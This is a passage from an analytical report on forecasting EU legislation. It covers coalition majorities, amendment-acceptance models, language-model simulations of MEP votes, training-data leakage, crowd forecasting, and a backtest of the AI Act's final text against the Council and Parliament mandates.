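The omnibus was unusual. CEPS estimates that the centrist majority holds in about 85% of plenary votes. SIEPS's *The Centre Is Holding* (2026), based on 5,282 roll calls up to June 2026, also finds that the centre remains Parliament's main majority, and calls the radical right a fragmented and unreliable partner. If everyone votes, the right-wing majority can lose only 18 members and still win, compared with 38 for the centre. Papakostas and colleagues also found that the ECR and the Patriots were the least cohesive groups.

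The 85% figure is still a poor base rate for a particular law. It counts minor and major votes equally, and SIEPS finds that the EPP's ability to seek votes from parties to its right has strengthened it most on environmental regulation, migration and business policy. If these subjects made up a third of all votes and accounted for every case in which the centre did not hold, the centre would fail to hold in 45% of votes on them (15 / 33.3). The true figure is probably lower, since some of those cases occur on other subjects, but a 15% chance of the centre failing to hold looks too low for a proposal to relax business rules.

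More recent events also support this. Voxeurop's *The European Parliament's far-right cordon sanitaire is quietly unravelling* (2026) describes the regulation on returning irregular migrants, adopted in June 2026, as a step in the gradual breakdown of the mainstream groups' refusal to work with the far right. The three centrist groups later tried to negotiate a coalition for the second half of the term, but S&D and Renew suspended the talks on 25 November 2026 after the EPP sided with the far right again, according to Euronews' *S&D and Renew suspend coalition talks with the EPP* (2026).

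The EPP can also lose. In January 2026 the far left, the Greens, the far right and some centrist rebels won a vote, 334 to 324, to refer the EU's trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur to the Court of Justice. CEPS notes that Polish and French members of the EPP broke with their group.

Forecasts of content therefore need a separate estimate for each possible majority. Suppose a centrist mandate on the audit would be 70, a right-wing one would be 10, and the Council is at 30. If the outcome falls 40 to 45% of the way from the Council to Parliament, it would be 46 to 48 under the centrist mandate and 21 to 22 under the right-wing one.

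| Majority behind the mandate | Parliament's position | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| EPP, S&D and Renew | 70 | 46 to 48 |
| EPP and groups to its right | 10 | 21 to 22 |

If the right-wing majority has a 30% chance, the average prediction is about 39, an outcome that neither majority is expected to produce.

### The day a rapporteur is named

Who the rapporteur is should hardly change a forecast of whether or when a law will pass. The most useful fact about the rapporteur for forecasting the law's content is their political group. On a file that divides left and right, an EPP rapporteur is a reason to take the forecast of a right-wing mandate seriously, particularly if the proposal cuts rules for business. A rapporteur from S&D or Renew makes a centrist draft more likely but can't guarantee a centrist mandate, because the EPP can still amend the text with votes from the right.

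The rapporteur's own opinions justify a smaller adjustment. Suppose the median member wants 70 on the audit and the rapporteur wants 100. If the rapporteur can pull the mandate a fifth of the way from 70 to 100, the mandate becomes 76. The one-fifth figure is a guess.

Change in the predicted outcome = 0.40 to 0.45 × 6 = 2.4 to 2.7 points.

The choice of majority changed the same prediction by about 25 points. An hour spent finding out whether the EPP and S&D coordinators are talking to each other will therefore probably improve a forecast more than an hour spent reading the rapporteur's speeches. If there is time for the speeches too, the most useful are those that defend a national industry or repeat the home government's position, given Costello and Thomson's finding about national interests.

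The shadow rapporteurs are usually named next, followed by the draft report and the amendments. If S&D and Renew support the rapporteur's compromises, a centrist majority becomes more likely, though the omnibus had that support two weeks before it failed. If the EPP instead tables amendments that the ECR and the Patriots could vote for, forecasters have reason to raise the odds of a right-wing majority well before the plenary vote.

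## Do machine learning, language models or forecasting crowds do better?

Models trained on past amendments predict what a parliamentary committee will accept slightly better than simple rules do, and language models can predict how most members of Parliament will vote. Neither predicts what the final law will say, so these results can't be compared with the bargaining models' usual error of about 20 points. Human forecasters can forecast any outcome, including the final text, but comparing them fairly with models requires forecasts on the same question made on the same day.

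### Which amendments a committee accepts

Members of the European Parliament can propose thousands of changes to a single law. Kristof, Grossglauser and Thiran (2020), in *War of Words*, collected 237,177 amendments from 2009 to 2019 and split them into 449,493 edits, each a run of words that a member wanted to insert, delete or replace. Committees accepted 38% of the edits in the 2009–2014 term and 26% in the 2014–2019 term.

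Parliament doesn't publish the votes on individual edits, so the researchers counted an edit as accepted if it appeared in the committee's report. An idea that the committee adopted in different words therefore usually counts as rejected. This miscounting probably matters most on large files, where the groups merge many amendments into compromises. By this measure, committees accepted 9% of the 3,154 edits that members proposed to the GDPR, compared with 97% of the 96 edits to a law on transportable pressure equipment.

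The model works much like a chess rating system. It assigns each member a strength and each law a resistance to change. Edits to the same words compete with one another and with the Commission's text, and only one version can be chosen.

Chance of an edit = e^(strength of its authors) / (sum of e^(strength) over all competing edits + e^(resistance)).

Suppose one member wants to extend the audit in the invented hiring regulation to every system, and another wants to replace it with self-testing. Their strengths are 0.5 and 0, and the law's resistance is 1.

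Chance of audits for every system = e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^0 + e^1) = 1.65 / 5.37 = 31%.

Self-testing has a 19% chance, and the Commission's wording survives about half the time. If several members sign an edit, the model adds their strengths. A computer adjusts the strengths and resistances until they make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible.

Rapporteurs get a boost, which the researchers estimated at 1.18 in the first term and 1.31 in the second. If the member who wants audits for every system is also the rapporteur, the edit's strength rises from 0.5 to 1.81 and its chance of being accepted doubles to 62%. This doesn't prove that the role itself wins votes, because a rapporteur who has already talked to the shadow rapporteurs may propose mainly what the committee will accept.

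*War of Words II* (Kristof, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) added information about each edit, including its wording, and about its authors and the law. Its model also allows a member to be more persuasive on some subjects than on others. In this model, the rapporteur's boost was 1.12 in the first term and 1.19 in the second. Neither paper gives a margin of error for these figures, so the apparent growth in rapporteurs' influence may be noise.

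They scored each model by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the winning option across all cases. Lower scores are better. The figures in brackets in the table are these scores converted into the probability that each method typically gave to the actual outcome.

| Method, 2014–2019 term | New edits, mostly to laws already in the data | Edits to new laws |
|---|---|---|
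| Equal chance for every option | 0.939 (39%) | 0.947 (39%) |
| How often the Commission's text usually wins | 0.815 (44%) | 0.800 (45%) |
| Strengths and resistance only | 0.766 (46%) | 0.873 (42%) |
| Best model | 0.632 (53%) | 0.759 (47%) |

The first column overstates how well the models would forecast a real vote. In that test, they had already learned from the fate of other edits to the same law, but a committee normally votes on all of a law's amendments at about the same time, so a forecaster would not yet have those results. The second column reflects the position of someone forecasting a new proposal, and there the best model beats a simple success rate by about two percentage points. The researchers call this result mixed. They suggest that lawmaking changes over time, and note that their test was harsh because it required predictions for all later laws instead of just the next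 one.

The model is more useful for showing which facts help predict whether an edit is accepted. Knowing whether an edit came from the rapporteur improved the predictions more than knowing its authors' nationality, political group and gender combined. Edits that inserted "should" were more likely to be accepted, and those that inserted "must" were less likely. Edits to laws with "market" or "digital" in the title tended to fail. The strengths-only model did worse than the simple success rate when four or more edits competed for the same words, which is common on a fiercely contested law such as the GDPR.

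An amendment that Parliament accepts becomes part of its negotiating position, but the Council can still remove it in trilogue. In the one informal deal that Häge and Kaeding examined, about a third of Parliament's amendments survived fully or largely. At that rate, the rapporteur's proposal to audit every system, which has a 0.62 chance of being accepted by Parliament, would have about a 20% chance of becoming law (0.62 × 0.33).

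### Following the text to the end

To predict that last step directly, a model would need to learn from the final laws as well as the committee reports. Such data are beginning to become available. Tacea (2021), in *A New Research Agenda*, used text mining to record the changes at each stage of 529 justice and home affairs procedures, from the Commission's proposal to the published law.

Tools for comparing versions of a text have also improved. Ordinary edit distance treats a moved passage as deleted and rewritten. If negotiators moved a 200-word article on the register to another chapter, it would count 200 deletions and 200 insertions, even though the duty stayed the same. *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts* (Hermansson and Cross, 2016) introduces DocuToads, a program that recognises such moves. It works in any language, as long as both versions are in the same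 one.

Hermansson and Cross defend counting words because lawyers draft laws precisely and political conflict is usually about the exact wording, though that doesn't make all changed words equally important. They also criticise Wordfish, the word-frequency program Franchino and Mariotto used to find that the Council usually won in conciliation. They report that Wordfish matched hand-coded results in only 9 of 20 clear-cut cases, which is another reason to treat that finding with caution.

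DocuToads can't forecast anything by itself, because it needs both versions of a text. But during a negotiation, a forecaster can run it on two successive drafts from the Council presidency. If the article on audits has changed heavily and the rest hasn't, the governments are probably still bargaining over that article.

Whether a proposal will survive is easier to predict from its text where many proposals fail. *How Predictable is Your State?* (Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, 2018) used over a million bills from American state legislatures to predict which would reach a vote of the full chamber. On average 41% did, ranging from under 15% in New Jersey and Massachusetts to 75% in Colorado and Arkansas. Using only what was known when a bill was introduced, such as its sponsors, committee, title and description, the researchers improved accuracy by an average of 18% over always guessing each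 state's more common outcome.

An EU version of such a model would have much less room to improve on a simple guess, because always predicting adoption is already right about nine times in ten. It would also have far fewer failed proposals to learn from. The American data contain about 640,000 bills that never reached the floor, whereas the Commission withdrew 43 proposals in the whole 2019–2024 term.

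### Language models in the role of politicians

Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, used language models to simulate how individual members voted. They chose 47 important plenary votes from 2024, in which 710 members cast 27,770 individual votes. Each prompt described one member by name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and political group. It also included the speeches that the groups' representatives gave before the vote, in random order and with the names of politicians and parties removed. The model then produced some reasoning and chose to vote for, vote against or abstain.

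The researchers scored the results with a weighted F1 score, where 1 is perfect. For each kind of vote, F1 combines precision (the share of predictions that were right) and recall (the share of actual votes that the model found).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best language model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, had a weighted F1 score of 0.793, compared with about 0.67 for always predicting "for". About 77% of the real votes were "for", so always predicting it would give a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 1 on those votes, which is an F1 of 0.87. The F1 on the other two kinds of vote would be zero, so weighting each kind by its frequency gives 0.77 × 0.87, or about 0.67.

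The table also includes a simpler method. BERT, a small language model, classified the speech by a group's representative as for or against the proposal, and the method predicted that the whole group would vote the same way.

| Group | Always "for" | Representative's speech | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&D | 0.909 | 0.903 | 0.924 |
| Renew | 0.901 | 0.892 | 0.900 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 0.768 | 0.860 | 0.867 |
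| EPP | 0.762 | 0.823 | 0.804 |
| The Left | 0.521 | 0.615 | 0.711 |
| ECR | 0.283 | 0.536 | 0.592 |
| Identity and Democracy, far right (since dissolved) | 0.135 | 0.454 | 0.529 |
| All members | 0.666 | 0.762 | 0.793 |

Llama scored highest for the centre-left and liberal groups, but always answering "for" did almost as well there. It scored lowest for groups on the right, where it improved most on that simple rule.

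The EPP is the most important group to forecast because it can choose between two majorities, and the simpler method did better for it. Llama got the EPP's majority position wrong on five of the 47 votes, all on transport or the environment, while always predicting "for" would have been wrong on six. On the AI Act, Llama correctly predicted every group's position except that of Identity and Democracy, which it predicted would oppose the law.

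Llama also almost never predicted an abstention. Kreutner and colleagues suggest this is partly because the prompts left out strategy. An opposition group is freer to abstain than a group in the majority, which needs its members' votes. A member torn between the national party and the European group may also abstain to avoid choosing.

Most of the predictive power seems to come from party membership. When the researchers gave a smaller version of Llama only a member's name and national party, it scored 0.722, against 0.728 when given every attribute. When they replaced the speeches with invented ones that argued the opposite, the larger model's score without the reasoning step fell only from 0.772 to 0.753. The simulated votes of members from groups at either end of the political spectrum changed most, so the model was least reliable at keeping to those members' views.

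Even a perfect simulation of this kind would come late, because the representatives speak just before the vote. By then, most contested laws already have a provisional agreement that Parliament will almost certainly approve. A simulation would be more useful before a vote on a negotiating mandate, such as the one the plenary rejected in the sustainability omnibus of 2025. But that ballot was secret, so there are no individual votes to test a simulation against.

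### Drafting a text that can pass

Language models have also been tested on writing texts that would win a majority. *PoliCon* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 2,225 records of European Parliament debates and votes between 2009 and 2022. A model received the positions of two, four or six political groups and an invented distribution of seats, then drafted a resolution. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, estimated what share of each group would vote for it.

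With six groups, the best models' drafts won a simple majority in 93% of cases and a two-thirds majority in 63%. Copying the largest group's position achieved these majorities in 73% and 28% of cases, respectively. The successful drafts usually depended on the largest group's votes. The researchers warn that the test doesn't predict Parliament's actual positions. Its pass rates also can't be used as adoption rates, because the seat numbers were random.

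The model that estimates the votes is more interesting for forecasting than the models that write the drafts. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with the groups' real votes. They were off by an average of about 14 percentage points (1.36 steps on a scale where each step is a tenth of a group's members).

An error of that size can change the result of a close vote. The EPP has 188 members, so 14 points is about 26 votes. The EPP and the groups to its right can lose only 18 votes and still have a majority. A correlation of 0.83 is therefore high enough to tell supporters from opponents, but often too low to predict whether a narrow coalition will hold.

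Two papers from 2026 simulate negotiations. One of them, *Digital Pantheon*, uses language models to represent Belgian parties negotiating a coalition government. It traces each clause of the simulated agreement to a party and its manifesto, then compares the agreement with the one the real parties adopted. A similar test for the EU would give the models the two mandates and compare the compromise they reach with the actual law.

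*Preserving Disagreement* (2026) reports that language models assigned different values tend to drift into artificial consensus when they discuss a policy. Using a different underlying model for each point of view reduced this effect substantially. A simulated trilogue with this bias would reach agreement too often, and might well have produced a deal on the ePrivacy Regulation, on which the real negotiators never agreed.

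Language models may be more useful for preparing the inputs to other forecasts. Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, compared lobby groups' position papers with members' speeches and amendments to find pairs with similar views. They checked the results against Twitter, where some members and lobbies had shared each other's posts. Their best method gave a pair linked in this way a higher score than an unlinked pair 77% of the time. They stress that similar views don't prove influence. A forecaster could use the same approach to draft a list of who wants what on each article, then check it by hand before putting the positions into a bargaining model.

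### When the model has already seen the answer

A language model trained on text from after a vote may have memorized the result. Researchers call this leakage, and it can make a model with no forecasting skill look good. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about whether past proposals became law. It has memorized 40 of the outcomes and gives each of those a probability of 99%. On the other 60 questions, it does no better than the base rate, with a Brier score of 0.09.

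Average Brier score = 0.4 × 0.0001 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.054.

The score is 40% better than the base rate's, but the model would have no advantage on a proposal that is still pending.

Kreutner and colleagues chose Llama 3 because its stated training cut-off was earlier than the first vote they studied, in January 2024. They couldn't verify that date, and the developer of Qwen2.5, the other model they used, doesn't disclose one. A cut-off before the vote also doesn't exclude information that was already public about a file. For example, the negotiators reached their provisional agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, and anyone who knew that could have guessed how the main groups would vote.

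PoliCon is more exposed to the risk that the model remembered the results, because its records end in 2022 and OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini in 2024. In one check, the researchers asked people with a background in AI or law to rate 100 newly written resolutions, which the model could not have memorized. The model's estimates differed from the raters' by 1.61 steps on average, not much more than they differed from the real votes. This suggests the model was doing more than recalling results, but it only shows agreement with the raters, who may be wrong about how politicians would vote.

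Leakage can also come from the inputs. A biography downloaded after a vote may mention how the member voted, and a web search may return a page updated after the decision.

These language models are old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones may predict much better. But votes from 2024 are no longer a fair test for current models, because the results are probably in their training data. The cleanest test is to have a model forecast the outcomes of proposals that are still pending.

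### Comparing crowds with models

Forecasts of pending laws allow a fair comparison between people and machines, because neither can have read about the outcome. On sites such as Metaculus, many users estimate the probability of an event and the site combines their answers. On prediction markets such as Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay out if the event happens, and the price serves as a probability. None of the studies above compares its model with such forecasters, so they don't show whether a crowd would do better.

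Such a comparison depends heavily on when each forecast was made. Suppose a crowd forecasts whether the hiring regulation will become law by the end of next year. It gives a 70% chance on the day of the proposal, 85% once both mandates exist and 97% after the provisional agreement. If the law passes in time, the forecasts score as follows.

| Date of forecast | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
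| Commission's proposal | 70% | 0.090 |
| Both mandates adopted | 85% | 0.023 |
| Provisional agreement | 97% | 0.001 |

A crowd that started forecasting only after the provisional agreement would have a far better average score than a model that answered on the first day, even if the crowd knew no more about EU politics.

A handful of questions is also too few to show which forecaster is better. If a crowd gives ten proposals a 95% chance each and all ten pass, its Brier score is 0.0025, which beats the 0.01 of someone who always says 90%. If one of the ten fails, the ranking reverses, with the crowd scoring 0.0925 and the other forecaster 0.09. About one proposal in ten fails, so a set of ten will often include a failure.

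A crowd can be compared with a bargaining model only if the forecasters are asked what the law will say. They could give a probability for each possible version of the audit clause, say 60% for self-testing (30 on the issue scale), 30% for an independent auditor for large employers (70) and 10% for an independent auditor for every system (100). The average of that forecast is 49 and its median is 30. If the final law requires self-testing, the average misses by 19 points and the median is exactly right, so the organisers have to choose which one to use before the outcome is known.

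## Would these methods have predicted the AI Act?

These methods would have partly predicted the AI Act. In April 2021, base rates would have correctly predicted that the Act would pass, but put the date about 14 months too early. By June 2023, the Council and Parliament both had mandates, and the midpoint between their positions gave a rough but usable forecast for most of the disputes. None of the methods would have predicted the rules on general-purpose AI, because the Commission's proposal contained no such rules.

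### From proposal to law

The Commission's proposal, published on 21 April 2021, sorted AI systems by risk. It would ban a few practices, such as public authorities scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Systems for listed "high-risk" uses, including hiring, lending and policing, would have to meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Most other systems would face few new duties or none.

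The Council needed four presidencies to reach a position. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), Portugal started the technical talks, Slovenia wrote a first partial compromise, France redrafted the remaining articles by June 2022, and the Czech presidency produced several more versions. The governments' ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 18 November 2022, and the ministers adopted it as their general approach on 6 December.

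Parliament took longer to agree its position. Two committees shared the file, and their co-rapporteurs were Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the S&D group, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian member of Renew. They presented their draft report in April 2022 and planned a committee vote for early 2023, but the vote slipped to May. The plenary adopted Parliament's position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament.

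Trilogues began the same day. In July the negotiators settled some of the easier articles. In early October the Spanish presidency hoped to agree on the list of high-risk uses and the law's scope, but made no progress. At the fourth meeting, on 24 October, the negotiators agreed on which listed systems could be exempt from the high-risk rules. The fifth meeting began on 6 December and ended three days later in a provisional agreement. According to European Sources Online, Parliament approved the deal on 13 March 2024, the Council followed on 21 May, and the presidents of the two institutions signed the law on 13 June.

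A forecast based on the 24-month average for non-urgent files would have put the AI Act's signature in April 2023, before Parliament had a mandate. The file took 38 months. Nearly 26 of them passed before both Parliament and the Council had mandates, and the trilogues lasted less than six. The last stage, from provisional agreement to signature, took the usual six months.

### Six disputes, four texts

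The following exercise applies the methods to the AI Act after the fact. Anyone who places the Act's outcomes on a scale today already knows them, and also knows which disputes turned out to matter. The exercise can therefore show how the methods work on a real AI law, but it can't count as a successful forecast.

The table compares four texts: the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the Council's general approach, the amendments in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), and the enacted law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). "Deployers" are the organisations that use an AI system, as opposed to the providers that develop it.

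| Issue | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Law, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine, as a share of worldwide turnover | 6% | 6% | 7% | 7% |
| Main start date, after entry into force | 24 months | 36 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Ban with exceptions, including 32 types of crime | Ban with wider exceptions | Ban without exceptions | Ban with narrower exceptions, including 16 types of crime |
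| Emotion recognition | No ban | No ban | Ban in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Ban in workplaces and education |
| Exemption filter for listed high-risk systems | No exemption | Exempt if the output is purely accessory to a decision | Exempt if there is no significant risk, after notice to an authority | Exempt if there is no significant risk, with self-assessment and registration |
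| Fundamental-rights impact assessment | None | None | Almost all deployers of high-risk systems | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers |

On each issue scale, 0 is the Council's position and 100 is Parliament's. The enacted law then needs a score on each of the six scales.

The law took Parliament's maximum fine of 7% of turnover, which scores 100. Each text also set a maximum in euros. The Council wanted €30 million and Parliament €40 million, and the law has €35 million, which scores 50. For most companies, the higher of the two limits applies. That is the percentage for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so the percentage seems the better measure for the firms that most of the argument was about.

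These maximums are for breaking the bans. For breaches of most other duties, the Council wanted the heavier fines, up to €20 million or 4%, while Parliament wanted €10 million or 2%. The law has €15 million or 3%, exactly halfway between them. For giving authorities incorrect information, the Council's limit was €10 million, Parliament's was €5 million, and the law's is €7.5 million. Predicting the midpoint would have given the correct euro amount in all three cases.

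Even the provisional agreement didn't settle every number. *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), the Council of the EU's announcement of the deal, gave the turnover-based cap on fines for supplying incorrect information as 1.5%, but the enacted figure is 1%.

Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French Presidency of EU Council specifies amount of fines applicable* reported that the French presidency proposed extending the wait before the law applied from two years to three. The Council kept that change in its general approach. The law applies from 2 August 2026, two years after it entered into force, so it scores 100. That score does not cover the provisions with other start dates. In Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, which reproduces the original timetable, the bans apply from February 2025 and the rules for AI built into regulated products from August 2027. The start date for the bans,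 six months after entry into force, is far outside the range between the two mandates.

Score for the bans = (36 − 6) / (36 − 24) × 100 = 250.

The three-year wait for regulated products scores 0, so the score of 100 describes only the main date. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, an amending regulation of July 2026 has since changed how the Act takes effect.

**Live biometric identification.** This software recognises people by their faces or other features as they pass a camera. *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023) lists it first among the bans that Parliament added or widened. Parliament's main demand was a ban with no exceptions, but the law lets police use the software to look for missing people, respond to threats to life, and search for suspects in 16 types of crime. A score of 30 seems fair. Counting only the types of crime would put the outcome near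 the middle, since 16 is half the Commission's 32, while someone who thinks the only real question was whether police could use the technology at all would say 0.

Parliament wanted to ban emotion recognition in four settings and got bans in two, which gives a score of 50. The score gives equal weight to a ban in schools and a ban in police stations, and it doesn't account for the law's exception for medical and safety uses, such as detecting a tired driver.

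**The exemption filter.** The two mandates differed on which systems could escape the high-risk rules and on who would check. A single scale can't represent both disputes, so this one covers only the checking. Under the Council's text, a provider could use the exemption without telling anyone. Parliament wanted the provider to notify a national authority, which would have three months to object. The law scores about 50 because it requires the provider to document its reasoning and register the system, but not to wait for an answer. The Commission's proposal can't be placed on this scale because it had no exemption.

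A scale for the other dispute might run in the opposite direction. In September 2023, Parliament's negotiators wanted looser criteria that would give providers more freedom to classify their own systems, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023).

**Fundamental-rights impact assessments** require a deployer to work out, before using an AI system, whom it might harm and how. The requirement applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It leaves out most private employers, including those that use AI to hire, and the law drops the six-week consultation that Parliament wanted. This outcome scores roughly 50, though anything from 25 to 75 would be defensible.

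### How far off the simple predictions were

The three predictions are that the Council gets its way (0), that Parliament does (100), and that the two meet halfway (50).

| Issue | Outcome | Error of Council's position | Error of Parliament's position | Error of midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Main start date | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Live biometric identification | 30 | 30 | 70 | 20 |
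| Emotion recognition | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Exemption filter | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Rights assessments | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| **Average** | **63** | **63** | **37** | **20** |

Predicting the midpoint gave the smallest error, 20 points, which is also typical of the bargaining models. That is only 5 points below the benchmark error for always answering 50, which is the same as predicting the midpoint on a scale with a mandate at each end. Most of the useful information was in the mandates themselves, which set the ends of each scale.

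Moving the forecast towards the Council, as the research on trilogues suggests doing, would have made it worse. A prediction of 42.5 on each issue, the middle of the 40 to 45% range, is off by 25 points on average. Six issues from one law are too few to justify abandoning the adjustment, especially since the scores depend heavily on how they are coded.

| Change to the coding | Council's position | Parliament's position | Midpoint |
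|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 37 | 20 |
| Fine in euros instead of turnover | 55 | 45 | 12 |
| Lower scores for Parliament: biometrics 0, filter 25, assessments 25 | 50 | 50 | 33 |
| National security exemption in place of fines, scored at 10 | 48 | 52 | 18 |

The midpoint is the most accurate prediction in every row, but its error ranges from 12 to 33. It is even less certain which institution did better. The last row replaces the issue of fines with the exclusion of military and national security uses from the law, a dispute the Council mostly won. That one substitution turns a clear win for Parliament into a near tie, so a claim that Parliament "won" the AI Act depends heavily on which issues are counted.

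The list is also biased because it leaves out quieter disputes, some of which followed a pattern that a forecaster could use. Only the Council wanted to let companies test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a supervised "sandbox", and it got this with extra safeguards. Only Parliament wanted to require every country to set up a sandbox, and it got this too, though countries can share one. The rights assessments followed the same pattern. When one side adds something and the other has no position on it, it may be better to predict that a more limited version will survive than that the addition will be deleted.

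All these forecasts also depend on mandates that did not exist until June 2023. On the day of the proposal, the obvious prediction was the Commission's text, which scores 0 on fines, 100 on the start date, about 10 on biometrics, and 0 on emotion recognition and rights assessments. Its average error on these five issues is 44 points, compared with 24 for the midpoint.

### Why the governments gave way on some issues

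Rights assessments are a hard case for any model that treats issues separately. The governments didn't want a duty to carry them out, and existing law contained nothing quite like it, so the Council's position and the reference point were both 0. The Nash solution with that reference point predicts 0, because any such duty would leave the Council worse off than no agreement on that issue.

The Spanish presidency explained the concession in a note to the ambassadors on 24 November 2023. According to the Council of the EU, the presidency thought it "absolutely necessary" to accept some form of assessment to get a deal on the whole text. It also described the issue as closely linked to the bans and to the exceptions for police. In effect, it was proposing the kind of trade that the position exchange model describes, in which a side concedes on an issue it cares less about to protect its position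 on one it cares about more.

The outcomes fit that account. The governments kept live biometric identification for police, and kept emotion recognition by police and border guards out of the bans. They conceded a ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools, where their own authorities had less at stake. The presidency also warned in its note that the governments had very little flexibility on the bans. So a forecaster who knew in advance that actor salience was highest on policing could have placed biometrics below 50 and the rest somewhat above. But this explanation is easy to give in hindsight, and an equally neat one could have been given if the police had lost their exceptions and employers had kept emotion recognition.

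### The negotiators' own drafts

The mandates were soon out of date. By 10 July 2023, less than four weeks after the first trilogue, the presidency was asking governments to accept rights assessments for public-sector deployers, according to the Council of the EU. In November it added private companies that provide services of general interest. The law went a little further and also covered lenders and insurers. If the July version sits at 25 on the scale and the November version at 40, the error from using the latest draft would have fallen from 50 to 25 to 10.

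On 17 October the presidency sent the ambassadors a list of "landing zones", its term for possible compromises between the two sides. According to the Council of the EU, one was to limit the biometric exception for suspects to 16 serious crimes. The enacted list also has 16, but it drops arson and racism and adds environmental crime and the seizure of aircraft or ships. The presidency also suggested that only a judge could authorise a search, but the law still allows an independent administrative authority to do so.

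For emotion recognition, the same paper offered either a limited ban in all four settings, with exemptions, or a ban only in workplaces and education. The second option became law. Both would score around 50, so a company selling such software to border guards could not have learned from a forecast of 50 whether it would still have a market. It could have learned this from the November note, because by then the presidency had chosen the second option.

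These papers were marked for limited distribution, but journalists obtained them. Euractiv described the October landing zones before the trilogue of 24 October, and IAPP's *European Council presidency circulates AI Act compromise text for law enforcement* (2023) relayed Euractiv's report of the November text before the final talks. A forecaster who read the specialist press therefore knew the likely shape of several clauses two to seven weeks ahead.

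A landing zone is only one side's suggestion. The presidency took compromise texts on three topics to the October talks in Strasbourg, but none were agreed. A draft reflects what the presidency thinks it can get accepted, which may differ from what Parliament will accept, though the two turned out to be close for the AI Act.

### The issue that was not in the proposal

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI systems according to their use. For example, a system for screening job applicants was high-risk because of what it did. This approach made it hard to deal with general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The proposal had no rules specifically for these models.

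EU governments had added general-purpose AI to their draft of the AI Act before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, although ChatGPT is usually blamed or credited for the addition. The text that their ambassadors approved on 18 November contained a new title that would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to these systems. It left the Commission to work out how in a later implementing act, over which the governments would keep the final say. Ministers adopted the text six days after ChatGPT's release.

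ChatGPT changed the importance of the issue and the form of the rules. Parliament wrote a separate article on "foundation models" that set out duties in the law itself and applied them to the models before anyone built them into a product. It isn't clear whether Parliament's mandate or the Council's was stricter. The Council's pointed to a heavier set of requirements but postponed deciding what they would mean, so placing the two mandates on a single scale from 0 to 100 would be guesswork.

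The Spanish presidency then tried a tiered approach that neither mandate had proposed. Its draft of 5 November 2023 would have required all providers of such models to document them and show compliance with copyright law, and providers of the most powerful models to assess systemic risks and undergo audits as well, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023).

Several governments, including France and Germany, objected. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that on 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper asking for a code of conduct instead of rules in the law, with no sanctions at first. They were now asking for less than the Council's official position, the general approach, which all three had supported a year earlier. A technical meeting on 27 November, nine days before the final trilogue, made no progress on the question, according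 to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

The presidency's answer of 28 November combined the two ideas. According to the Council of the EU, the law would contain binding duties, but providers could show they met them by following a code of practice. The heavier tier would cover any model that was trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

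The enacted law has the same structure. It is tougher in one respect, because it presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier above 10^25 operations, a threshold ten times lower. It is milder in another, because only providers in that tier have a separate duty to evaluate their models, which the November draft had imposed on all providers. The three governments did not get a purely voluntary system, but they did get a code, and fines for these providers start a year after their duties do.

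In late November, the mandates were a better guide than the joint paper to the simple question of whether the law would contain binding duties for these models. Both mandates included binding rules, as did the final law. The joint paper was more recent and more dramatic, but it suggested the opposite outcome.

### Why a fixed list of issues could not include it

The bargaining models take the list of disputed issues as given and cannot add to it. The exchange model comes closest because it links issues, but it only covers trades between issues already on the list.

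For general-purpose AI, forecasters did not have two positions to compare until June 2023, and the tiered structure that became law took shape that autumn. About six months before the deal, a forecaster could have asked whether the law would contain binding duties, but could not have described the eventual solution until a few weeks before the deal.

A backtest hides this problem if it takes its list of issues from the finished law. Adding general-purpose AI to the table above as a seventh issue would give the midpoint another respectable score, even though a forecaster in 2021 would not have had that issue on the list. There is no natural way to measure the error from omitting an issue.

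Forecasters can allow for such surprises without knowing what they will be. If, for example, developments in AI added a major new dispute to a pending law about once every five years, the chance of at least one between the proposal and the deal would rise with the length of the talks.

Chance over 32 months = 1 − e^(−32/60) = 41%.

Chance over 12 months = 1 − e^(−12/60) = 18%.

The rate of one in five years is a guess, and it may be too low given the pace of AI development since 2021. Even so, the calculation is a reason to attach a warning to any early forecast of a long AI file that the final law may contain a chapter the forecast doesn't mention.

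### Could a forecaster have known the governments' positions?

The simple predictions above treat the Council as a single actor. To run the compromise model, a forecaster would have needed data on each of the 27 governments' positions and how important each issue was to them (salience), preferably collected while negotiations were still under way.

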